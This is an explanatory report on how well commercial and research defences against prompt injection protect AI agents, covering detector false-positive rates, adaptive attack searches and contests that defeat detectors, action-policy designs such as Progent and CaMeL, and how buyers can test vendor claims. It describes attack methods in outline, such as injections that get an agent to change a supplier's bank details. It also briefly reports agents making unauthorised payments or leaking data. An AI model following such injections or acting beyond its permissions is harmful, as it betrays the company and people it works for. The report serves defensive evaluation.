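Liu could not include closed commercial services, so the best study omits the products that most companies would buy. The main independent figures for one of them, Lakera Guard (now part of Check Point), come from *BELLS-O* by Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), which compares 33 systems for screening prompts and responses. None of the three works for a vendor of such systems. They tested Lakera Guard with its default policy on two public prompt-injection datasets that included 1,766 harmless prompts.

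| System | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| Best general-purpose model | 69.2% | 2.6% |

In Waibl and colleagues' test, Lakera Guard's detection rate was a little below the 98% that Check Point advertises, but its false-positive rate was almost 30 times the advertised limit of 0.5%. This doesn't prove the advertising false, because Check Point doesn't describe its test, and Waibl and colleagues did not adjust the policy to their own data, as Lakera tells customers to do. *Gate AI* (2026), a paper from a competitor, attributes Lakera's advertised false-positive rate of 0.1% to 0.2% to an internal Lakera benchmark. The competitor has an interest in saying so, but a difference between benchmarks would explain the gap. A buyer who uses the product without adjusting it would be wise to expect a false-positive rate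 closer to the one Waibl and colleagues measured.

PIGuard looks like the better choice in this table, where it flagged 0.3% of the harmless prompts. But it flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs in Liu's results, which gives buyers reason to hesitate. Developers could also have trained on the two public sets, since both are at least two years old. The general-purpose models were at a disadvantage because Waibl and colleagues asked them whether a text was harmful, not whether it contained an injection.

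Lakera Guard's results on jailbreaks were more extreme. It detected 95.3% of them but also flagged 81.9% of harmless prompts. Many of those harmless prompts were innocent questions that used wording typical of jailbreaks, and Waibl and colleagues counted them as harmless because of what they asked for. Lakera could fairly reply that its product is supposed to flag that wording. The study also excluded agents and real traffic, so it doesn't show how Lakera Guard performs on tool outputs.

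Customers can't easily check a product's verdicts on their own traffic. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), three Microsoft researchers, explain in *CorrectGuard* that commercial products often return only a decision, with no score, and that privacy rules can forbid staff from reading the text behind it. They tried using another model to estimate whether each verdict was right. As stand-ins for commercial products, they tested three open guardrails on 13 public datasets covering harmful content, jailbreaks and injections. On average, the guardrails missed 46% to 59% of the texts they should have flagged and falsely flagged 6% to 10% of the rest.

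The weakest guardrail was right 58% of the time. When GPT-5.4 received ten labelled examples and then the guardrail's verdicts, it correctly judged whether a verdict was right 84% of the time. A company could use this improvement to find the verdicts most in need of review. But the gain varied widely between datasets, and for another guardrail the same method helped on only 6 of the 13 datasets. A customer who can't read its traffic would not know which kind of dataset that traffic resembles.

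## Does blocking hold against an attacker who adapts?

Most of the detection rates reported so far come from static tests, which use a fixed list of attacks. An attack is adaptive when the attacker revises it in response to the defence, for example by rewording an email that failed. Detectors do much worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones.

### Why a fixed list flatters a detector

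A static test measures the average result over a fixed list of attacks, but an attacker needs only one version that works. Suppose each new version of an attack has a 5% chance of success, which would look good in a static test, and the attempts are independent. The attacker then has a 64% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts, by the same formula that gave the share of harmless tasks stopped.

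Real attempts are not independent. Attackers who learn from each failure do better than the formula predicts, and those who come up against a model's most consistent behavior do worse. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent. Adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred. The formula would give 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred, so some situations resisted even persistent attackers. Still, the first-attempt rate greatly understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

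In earlier work on image classifiers, developers kept publishing defences against doctored images, and other researchers kept breaking them with small changes to known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that language-model defences are now tested less well than image classifiers were a decade ago, because so many developers reuse old lists of attacks. They add that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break.

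### Twelve defences, retested

Nasr and colleagues, a group of 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and other organisations, retested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. They presented the work in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference. Three of the defences add instructions to the model's prompt, three retrain the model, four are separate detectors, and two use a test that is meant to be secret from the attacker. Most of the developers had reported attack success close to zero.

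For eight of the defences, including all four detectors, the researchers used AgentDojo, the simulated office that Liu also used. They chose 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and ran an automated search on each. A language model proposed a text, the software tried it on the defended agent, and the result guided the next proposal, for up to 800 attempts. These are the results when the agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

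| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search | Median attempts to first success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74.2% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72.2% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39.2% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 58.8% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39.2% |

PIGuard held up best, but an agent using it finished barely half as many harmless tasks as an agent with no detector. That fits the high false-positive rate Liu measured for PIGuard on the same benchmark. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would stay as resistant if it were tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate. The median counts only the combinations that the search eventually broke, so it understates the effort needed to break PIGuard. The Protect AI row omits some attacker goals that became impossible because the detector mistook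 the data the attacker wanted for an attack and removed it.

The results also depended on the model. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and no detector, the fixed attack never succeeded, while the search succeeded in 75% of cases. PIGuard lowered the search's success rate to 49% and Model Armor lowered it to 56%, but Prompt Guard left it at 75%. Nasr and colleagues believe that more computing power would raise these success rates, but they did not test this.

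Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers trained to ignore injected instructions, has been tested against both fixed attacks and adaptive search. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a fixed set of attacks on command-line agents and found that this training cut attack success on the 70-billion-parameter model from 29.6% to 7.8%. In Nasr and colleagues' test of the same model, a fixed attack succeeded 5% of the time and the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

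### People against detectors

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo tasks and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. The organisers did not tell them which defences, if any, were in place.

The contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of them made separate attempts and the search ran once. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, only one beat the search, with a 75% success rate.

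The success rates of single submissions are harder to interpret. On five of the six models in the Prompt Guard challenge, people succeeded more often with the detector than without it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 23.8% with the detector and 9.3% without. The detector is very unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the most likely explanation is that different people entered the two challenges, or that they practised on one first. Either way, Prompt Guard's effect was too small to be visible among those differences.

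MELON, one of the two defences with a hidden test, did better. It runs the model a second time without the user's request and checks whether the agent still makes the same tool calls, which would suggest that the instruction came from the tool output. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of human attackers' submissions that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4%. But the automated search still succeeded against it in 89% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

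Nasr and colleagues call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. The web scans suggest that most injections on public pages are of that kind. But when Nasr and colleagues stacked several detectors, their search still found attacks that got through.

### What the attacker had to know

These results depend on how much access the attacker had. At one extreme, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) assumed complete access to the agent's model and the defence, including all their parameters. It tested eight defences on 100 cases with two small open models, and attack success rose above 50% against every defence. Protect AI's free detector flagged 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the revised ones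 on one agent and 10% on the other.

An attacker could realistically have complete access to a detector that anyone can download, like that one, but not to a service that runs on a vendor's own servers. The models were also weak by today's standards, and Zhan and colleagues did not measure how the defences affected harmless tasks.

Nasr and colleagues gave their search less information, but it still received the detector's verdict and confidence score and the agent's response for each attempt. They also assumed ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take.

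A vendor of a hosted product could raise several reasonable objections to these experiments. Many commercial detectors return only a verdict, as Faulkner and colleagues noted, and the outsider who emails an accounts department would not receive even that. The outsider also wouldn't know which model the agent uses, what the worker will ask it to do or how the customer has set the detector. Dozens of similar emails to one inbox would be an obvious pattern, and the vendor may respond to it. In the experiments, the detectors stayed the same throughout and nobody was watching for repeated attempts.

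Some of the results weaken these objections. The researchers broke Model Armor, a proprietary product, without access to its parameters. The contest participants saw no detector scores and did not know about the defences, yet they won every scenario. On one Llama model, the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases without knowing about the defence and in 95% when it knew the design. The searches also needed little computing. Most stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, and the median success against the four detectors came within 50.

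An attacker may not need to practise on the victim. Anyone who can open an account with the same vendor can test wordings there and send only the best one to the victim's accounts department. That email would still face a different model, different settings and a different task, so its chance of success would be lower than 90%, but none of these experiments measured how much lower. The experiments do show that keeping the score secret offers little protection against people who can watch an agent respond.

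An attacker can also send one well-practised email to each of a thousand companies. Only a few need to succeed, and no single company would see a pattern. A vendor that screens mail for many of those companies might see one, which is a good argument for hosted detectors with shared intelligence.

### Starting from attacks found on real pages

Nasr and colleagues asked whether a determined attacker can beat a detector. A threat intelligence vendor might reply that its product only needs to stop the attacks people are using. Chen and colleagues, some of whom work for Perplexity, tested something close to that claim. Most of the injections in their benchmark came from live web pages that Perplexity's AI browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026.

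Chen and colleagues gave seven agents 1,024 tasks, each with a page containing an injection. The injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks when used as found, depending on the agent. They then let an automated attacker revise each injection, using feedback from the agent's failed runs, for up to 64 attempts. The success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five agents.

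Next, they placed their own detector in front of one of the weaker agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and repeated the attack. The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages containing the original injections.

| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded on the first attempt | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attacks that succeeded within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Attacks that succeeded within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
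| Average number of attempts | 9.73 | 16.98 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The average number of attempts counts a failed search as 64 attempts. The detector made attacks slower and more expensive, but most still succeeded. In 848 of the 862 successful attacks, the final version of the page got past the detector. The other 14 succeeded even though the detector blocked the page, in some cases because the attacker only wanted to disrupt the task and blocking the page did that.

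The most direct evidence on whether blocking known attacks stops later ones comes from a detector trained on thousands of injections from the same collection. It worked well against similar injections, but an automated attacker who started with one of those injections succeeded within eight attempts in most cases. Cisco's argument for rapid updates holds for copies of an attack, but an automated attacker can make eight revisions in far less time than the days or weeks Cisco needs to replace a model.

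The set-up favoured the attacker, as it did in Nasr and colleagues' study. The attacker could reset the test environment after each failure and review what the agent had done. Neither would be possible with a stranger's browser. Chen and colleagues describe feedback from the agent's runs but do not mention giving the attacker the detector's score, so their test is closer to an attack on a hosted product than Nasr and colleagues' search was. The attacker still had far more feedback than someone who emails an injection and cannot see how the agent responds.

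Revised attacks also succeeded more often when they only had to change the agent's answer than when they had to change something in the application, such as a setting or a file. The success rates were 40.57% and 7.90% against Claude Sonnet 5, and 81.43% and 28.52% against GPT-5.5. For a company worried mainly about harmful actions, choosing a more resistant model would have helped much more than adding this detector.

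The protected agent still finished the user's task in 182 of the 194 cases where an attack changed something. The accounts worker in the inbox example would get a correct summary and a full folder of invoices, and would have no reason to check the supplier's bank details.

Chen and colleagues also asked 15 models to classify pages as attacked or harmless and, separately, to carry out a task on the same pages. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also classified that page as attacked. A separate check can therefore catch many of the unrevised attacks that an agent would follow, even if the check uses the same model.

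Chen and colleagues sorted injections by type, position on the page and goal. They had seen 481 combinations by the end of 2025 and 614 by September 2026. The 133 new combinations came from more than 15,000 distinct injections, so fewer than one injection in a hundred introduced a new combination. This suggests that threat intelligence can keep up with common attacks. However, Perplexity found the pages with a classifier and a list of 25 patterns, so the count would miss any injections that neither detected.

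### Rules that do not depend on the text

An attacker faces a different problem with an action policy, because its rules apply however an email is worded. Narisetty and colleagues call such defences out-of-band, meaning they work outside the model, and note that security engineers have used similar designs since the 1970s.

One of them, Progent, limits each task to the tools and arguments it needs. A language model writes the rules and can revise them as the agent works. An ordinary program checks every tool call against the rules. For the inbox task, the rules might allow the agent only to read mail and save attachments to one folder. In its developers' tests, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

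Narisetty and colleagues ran their own tests of Progent in June 2026. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent, and ran three of AgentDojo's four applications three times each. For the adaptive attack, they wrote an injection aimed at the language model that writes Progent's rules, the only part of Progent that text can influence.

| Application | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
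|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent held against the adaptive attack, which did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the changes they made to influence the rule-writing model also made the injection less persuasive to the agent. They wrote a single attack design by hand, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search could try 800 versions against each target. Narisetty and colleagues say a stronger attack might succeed, particularly one that uses only tools the rules already permit. They build security tools based on designs like Progent's, so they had a commercial interest in a good result.

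The attacks on the workspace application never worked, even without Progent, so its rules prevented no attacks there, yet they halved the number of completed tasks. With Progent, the agent also made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

CaMeL, from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, separates planning from reading. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls in order. A second model, which cannot call tools, reads the emails and returns information such as an invoice number. CaMeL runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and who may receive it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy.

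In the inbox example, the program might fetch the emails, ask the second model which ones are invoices, save those attachments and write a summary. The outsider's line about bank details could not add a step, because the planning model had already finished the program when the email arrived. This made the attack certain to fail in most of the scenarios Nasr and colleagues had chosen, so they left CaMeL and similar designs out of their search. They warned that these designs suit only a limited set of tasks. Narisetty and colleagues did not run CaMeL either, and used its developers' figures to compare it with other systems. With CaMeL, an agent completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks while under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens.

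*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which proposes a rival system, reports a larger loss of usefulness in new runs of CaMeL. With CaMeL's policy checks on, every attack failed, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. With the checks off, many injections succeeded, including 138 of 141 in one group of trials. Separating planning from reading was therefore not enough on its own, and most of the protection in those trials came from the policies that made the agents much less flexible.

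### When the rules do not fit the agent

Progent and CaMeL are both designed for agents that call tools with clear names and arguments. Many coding agents instead run shell commands, and a single command can do almost anything. Nguyen and colleagues adapted both designs to shell agents and tested them on five models with a fixed list of attacks.

Neither adaptation measurably reduced attack success. Nine of the ten results were statistically indistinguishable from no defence, and in the tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Progent, attack success rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. The share of tasks GPT-4o mini completed fell from 54.0% to 31.5% with the CaMeL-style policy and to 17.0% with Progent.

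These figures may understate how well the rules work. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model judge from each agent's record whether it had been compromised, and told it to count any step towards the attacker's goal, even an unsuccessful one. An agent that tried to upload a password file and was stopped by the rules could therefore still count as compromised. This is a sensible test of whether a model resists persuasion, but it poorly measures a defence that leaves the model alone and blocks its actions. Nguyen and colleagues also limit their conclusion to their own adaptations, which included only part of CaMeL.

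The result is still a useful warning for buyers. A vendor may cite research on agents with well-defined tools to advertise its action policies, then apply those policies to a coding agent with broad shell access. There, the policies would either let some attacks through or block much of the agent's normal work.

Companies also connect several agents so that they can pass work to each other. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines such a group, in which CaMeL protects each agent separately. An injection that reaches one agent can pass to another in a message, which the second agent treats as a legitimate request. In the paper's example, the second agent then sends private information to the attacker. Protecting each agent separately may therefore not protect the group, so a buyer with several connected agents should ask whether a product tracks where data came from as it moves between them.

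### Checks on what leaves

An output check examines what the model produces before anyone receives it. In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues compared an output check with several other defences in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They placed three secrets, such as an access token, in a chatbot's standing instructions. An automated attacker tried to extract them by sending ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, learning from the replies. The output check was a simple program that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions.

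| Defence | Round in which the attacker extracted the secrets |
|---|---|
| Screening of incoming messages by patterns and a language model | 39 |
| Written rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules repeated at the start and end | 277 |
| Output check | Never |

The output check let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. After 25 rounds, none of the defences in the table had leaked every secret, so a short test would have made them look much more alike. Screening incoming messages, the method closest to a commercial prompt-injection detector, failed first.

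The output check's perfect score may overstate its protection, because the check and the scoring program both searched for exact text from the instructions. If the chatbot had paraphrased a secret or spelled it out letter by letter, the check would have let the reply through and the scoring program would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a model that recognises reworded leaks, although an attacker could try to mislead that model too.

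They also conclude that defences relying on the model all failed, which is true of each one used alone. But when they combined all the defences except the output check, the attacker extracted only fragments in 5,000 attacks. The worst reply scored 0.10, and a single secret scores 0.30, so no secret got out in a form that the scoring program could recognise. Combining imperfect defences limited the damage, at least in a test of that length. Deep and most of the other researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and they recommend its services in the paper.

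The test used direct attacks on a chatbot, not injections that reach an agent through its tools. An agent could still use the same kind of check. A company that knows its access keys and customer account numbers could search every outgoing email for them. This would restrict the agent little, because it would block only emails that contain those exact strings. It would occasionally block legitimate messages, such as one that gives a customer their own account number. Every message in the test was an attack, so the test did not measure a false-positive rate.

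The designs of the three defences suggest how each would deal with four attacks on the accounts department:

| Attacker's aim | Progent | CaMeL | Output check for known secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank details | Blocks, unless the rule-writing model allows the change | Blocks, because the plan has no such step | Passes |
| Email an access key to a stranger | Blocks, unless the rule-writing model allows the email | Blocks, because the plan has no such step | Blocks exact copies only |
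| Add a false urgent payment to the summary | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Get a false invoice paid, when the worker has asked the agent to pay all invoices | Passes if the rules allow payment to any account on an invoice | Passes or asks the worker, depending on the policy | Passes |

Narisetty and colleagues identify the false summary as a general limit of defences that control actions, and CaMeL's developers exclude such attacks from its guarantees. The attack in the last row is harder to stop because the worker did ask the agent to act on what the emails say. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independently developed systems, including CaMeL, leave a similar case unsolved. The usual answer is to ask a person to approve the action, but that person may not notice the false invoice among fifty genuine ones.

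A stricter rule could allow payments only to accounts already in the company's records, but it would delay the first payment to every new supplier until someone in finance had checked the account.

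## What evidence would show that a product works?

The number of attacks a product reports blocking is weak evidence that it prevented any harm. Suppose a product reports 1,000 blocked attacks in a month, and one in every thousand items it checks is an attack. At the share Shire and Kim calculated for such traffic, only 70 of the blocked items were attacks and the other 930 were harmless. If the company's model would have ignored 99% of injections anyway, the product prevented 0.7 successful attacks on average.

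The count also leaves out the attacks that the product missed, and it rises when the detector wrongly flags more harmless items. A detector that wrongly flagged twice as many would report 1,930 blocked attacks and prevent no more harm.

A better measure compares the same agent with and without the product:

attacks averted = *A* × (*m*₀ − *m*₁)

A product prevents *A*(*m*₀ − *m*₁) successful attacks, where *A* is the number of injections that reach the agent, *m*₀ is the attack success rate without the product, and *m*₁ is the rate with it. Both rates have to be measured with the same model, tools and permissions. If the model follows one injection in a thousand without the product, even a perfect detector prevents only one successful attack per thousand injections.

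The buyer also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. In the inbox example, a changed bank account and a misleading summary are different harms. A single rate for both could hide that a product stops one but never the other.

### How much the model resists by itself

The developers of the leading models publish estimates of *m*₀ in system cards, which report the results of a model's safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in which people attack AI models. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and several model developers. The benchmark uses attacks from Gray Swan's contests that had worked on several models. In its 37 scenarios, the attacker wants the agent to leak or destroy data, compromise a system,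 or spend money.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, has results from almost the same set of attacks. The table gives the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a scenario.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
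| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% |

A perfect detector would stop about 27 times as many of these attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol as on Fable 5.1. The settings differed, though, because Gray Swan ran the Claude models without safeguards designed for prompt injection, while OpenAI had Astra's safeguards switched on.

OpenAI's own test of indirect injection gives much lower success rates because it averages over single attempts. Attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such percentages describe attempts in a test environment, not the probability of a breach in practice.

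A model's score can change because the benchmark changed. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. The September figure is 4.8%, from a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios, 670 more attacks and a different test set-up. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. A vendor that tested without its product on the old version and with it on the new one would understate the product's effect, and the reverse would overstate it.

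The baseline also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the 78.6% rate to 57.1%.

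Customers may not know which model is answering. Fable 5.1 has filters for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests, and when one triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In Anthropic's hardest coding test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was among them. Fable 5.1 followed none of the injections in the 2,826 requests it answered. The filters determined which model answered each request, so the two groups differ in more than the model. Still, a safeguard against one kind of misuse seems to have made another kind easier. The switch made no measurable difference on Gray Swan's fixed list of attacks, so a static test would have missed the problem.

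The share of requests that go to the older model also changes over time. Fable 5.2, the November successor, still hands blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but it blocked about 60% fewer of them in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A company that measured its baseline in September would need to measure it again.

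### One safeguard on several models

Anthropic also ran its coding tests with and without its own injection probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The probes are not a commercial security product, but a buyer needs this kind of comparison. The attacker, Gray Swan's Shade program, was trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic considers these conditions far more favorable to the attacker than real ones.

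| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Share of successes averted | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, with reasoning | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% | 40, then 40 |
| Fable 5.1, with reasoning | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% | 38, then 36 |
| Fable 5, with reasoning | 86.87% | 34.09% | 61% | 40, then 39 |
| Sonnet 5, with reasoning | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% | 36, then 35 |
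| Sonnet 5, without reasoning | 40.30% | 37.51% | 7% | 40, then 40 |

The probes prevented four fifths of the successful attacks on one model and almost none on another. A vendor that tests its detector on the first kind of model could report an accurate figure that is of little use to customers who use the second. The last column gives the number of scenarios without probes and then with them, and the two numbers are close for every model. The probes made each attempt less likely to work, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded in nearly every scenario.

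These results cover only half of the comparison, because Anthropic does not report alongside them how many harmless tasks the probes interrupted.

### What a clean result proves

Vendors like to report that no attack succeeded. How much that proves depends on the number of trials. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that would still produce a clean result one time in twenty, set this equal to 0.05:

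(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 300 trials and no successes, the true rate could still be about 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a vendor needs about 3,000 trials without a success. A single success raises the upper limit on the rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials.

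The 200 failed attempts on Opus 4.6 are therefore consistent with a success rate of up to 1.5%. Anthropic's browser test, which made ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, is harder to interpret. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. With auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, none did. Treating all 1,100 attempts as independent gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the success rate with auto mode. But attempts at the same scenario are not independent, and if all ten always had the same outcome, the effective sample would be 110 and the limit 2.7%.

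The rule also holds only if the trials are a fair sample of the attacks that the buyer will face. Anthropic's testers had written the browser attacks against an earlier model, Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, relayed a report by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that an attack on auto mode in Claude Code, running on Opus 5, usually worked. Anthropic's result of zero successful attacks came from a browser and Rehberger's result from a coding agent, so both could be correct. Clean trials cannot rule out an attack that nobody tried in them. OpenAI similarly warns about its own results that finding no failures in a test does not establish that a model will behave reliably elsewhere.

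### A test that a buyer could run

The harmless text in the test should come from the buyer's own agents, because detectors that did well on one benchmark in Liu's study often did badly on another. For the accounts department, that means recording what its mail and supplier tools return during a few weeks of ordinary work and having people check a random sample for real attacks. A script can then replay the same tool calls on a copy of the data, as Liu's script did, with injections planted wherever an outsider could write, such as an email body, an invoice description or a supplier's name. The recorded outputs should be varied as well as numerous. If 2,500 of 3,000 are the same confirmation message, the buyer will learn little about how the detector handles invoices.

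The buyer should split the recorded outputs in half, let the vendor's staff adjust the settings freely on the first half, and fix those settings, including the threshold, before measuring results on the second. The vendor of a hosted product could update the detector partway through the test, but running a small control set at the start and again at the end would probably reveal the change.

The attacks should be newer than the version of the detector under test, since the vendor may have trained on anything older. A fair comparison between two vendors also can't use attacks that people wrote to beat one of them. Anthropic leaves some models out of its Gray Swan results because contestants had tailored their attacks to those models, which made the models look worse than their rivals.

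Part of the test should use an adaptive attacker, and the report should describe that attacker and state its budget, because success rates mean little without this information. Against Fable 5.1 in the 40 coding scenarios, Gray Swan's older attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts, and its newer one, which had trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 56.87%. The success rate also depends on whether it is measured by attempt or by scenario. In Anthropic's computer-use test, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.07%), but they were in different scenarios, so the attacker succeeded in 2 of the 14 scenarios.

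Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's parameters, those who see its scores, and those who see only its final output. Most outsiders who attack a hosted product are in the third group. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that fails after a day of computing on a GPU cluster should not count as secure in the way that encryption is. A company that processes large payments might apply that standard, while one that uses an agent to sort newsletters could reasonably settle for a test of 200 attempts and one tester's working day.

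Testing an action policy requires a different kind of attacker. Narisetty and colleagues describe the attacker's problem as getting the agent to do something harmful while staying within the rules, so the tester should receive the policy and look for harmful actions that it permits. Narisetty and colleagues also describe weaknesses in systems that track where data came from. These systems usually trust whatever the user types, so if a worker pastes a stranger's email into the chat, the system trusts the email as if the worker had written it. One such system, FIDES, treats data as trusted if the developer forgets to label it. A tester can check for both mistakes in an afternoon.

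The results should describe whole tasks. Each task needs to run in four ways:

| | No attack planted | Attack planted |
|---|---|---|
| Product off | How often the agent fails anyway | *m*₀ |
| Product on | How many more harmless tasks fail | *m*₁ |

Testing the agent with neither the product nor an attack shows which tasks it fails on its own, so that those failures aren't blamed on the product. Each combination of product or no product and attack or no attack needs several runs, because the same model can follow an injection on one run and not on the next. In runs with an attack, the buyer should record both whether the attacker succeeded and whether the worker's task was finished.

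### Shadow mode, then a randomised rollout

After the laboratory test, the buyer can run the product in shadow mode on live work to measure its false-positive rate on real traffic. Flagged text still reaches the model in this mode, so the buyer can also check the log to see whether the agent obeyed it. This gives a direct estimate of *m*₀ for real attacks, which the buyer could not get with blocking on. Until the buyer turns on blocking, actions such as payments should require a person's approval.

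Shadow mode won't reveal attacks the detector misses, and checking unflagged text by hand is slow. If one output in 10,000 contains an injection, a reviewer who reads 3,000 outputs will probably find none.

The buyer can then switch on blocking for a random half of tasks. Randomising prevents differences between teams from distorting the comparison, as they would if the most enthusiastic teams went first. This kind of rollout is a good way to measure how much a product interferes with agents' work. Suppose agents normally fail 5% of tasks and the product raises this to 7%. With about 2,200 tasks in each group, the buyer would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a test with a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none.

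Comparing a group that has the product with one that doesn't is a poor way to measure its benefit, because successful attacks are so rare. A company that sees one successful attack per million tasks would wait years for a meaningful difference. It can instead plant imitation attacks in both groups, such as an email telling the assistant to change the bank details of a supplier that doesn't exist. It would need roughly 1,500 planted attacks in each group to distinguish a success rate of 1% from one of 0.2%.

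A rollout can also reveal benefits that attack tests would miss, since agents cause harm without any attacker. OpenAI gave its models workplace tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-6 Astra produced an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 3.0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 8.0%, even when they had instructions on when to ask the user first. An action policy might prevent some of these outcomes, and a company that counts every harmful outcome would see that benefit.

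### Timing the updates

Vendors who sell threat intelligence promise fast protection against new attacks, and a buyer can measure how fast it is. The delay runs from when an attack first becomes public, or when the buyer reports one that the product missed, until the buyer's own installation blocks it, which may be some time after the vendor announces a rule. A script can replay the attack every hour, along with ten rewordings that the vendor has not received. If the original stops working on the second day but the rewordings still work on the tenth, the vendor has probably written a signature and not yet retrained its model. The script should also replay harmless emails, because a rushed rule may block some of them.

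A single case proves little, so the buyer should repeat this with perhaps twenty attacks over several months and look at the slowest as well as the median.

### Which test suits which claim

Vendors make several kinds of claim, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
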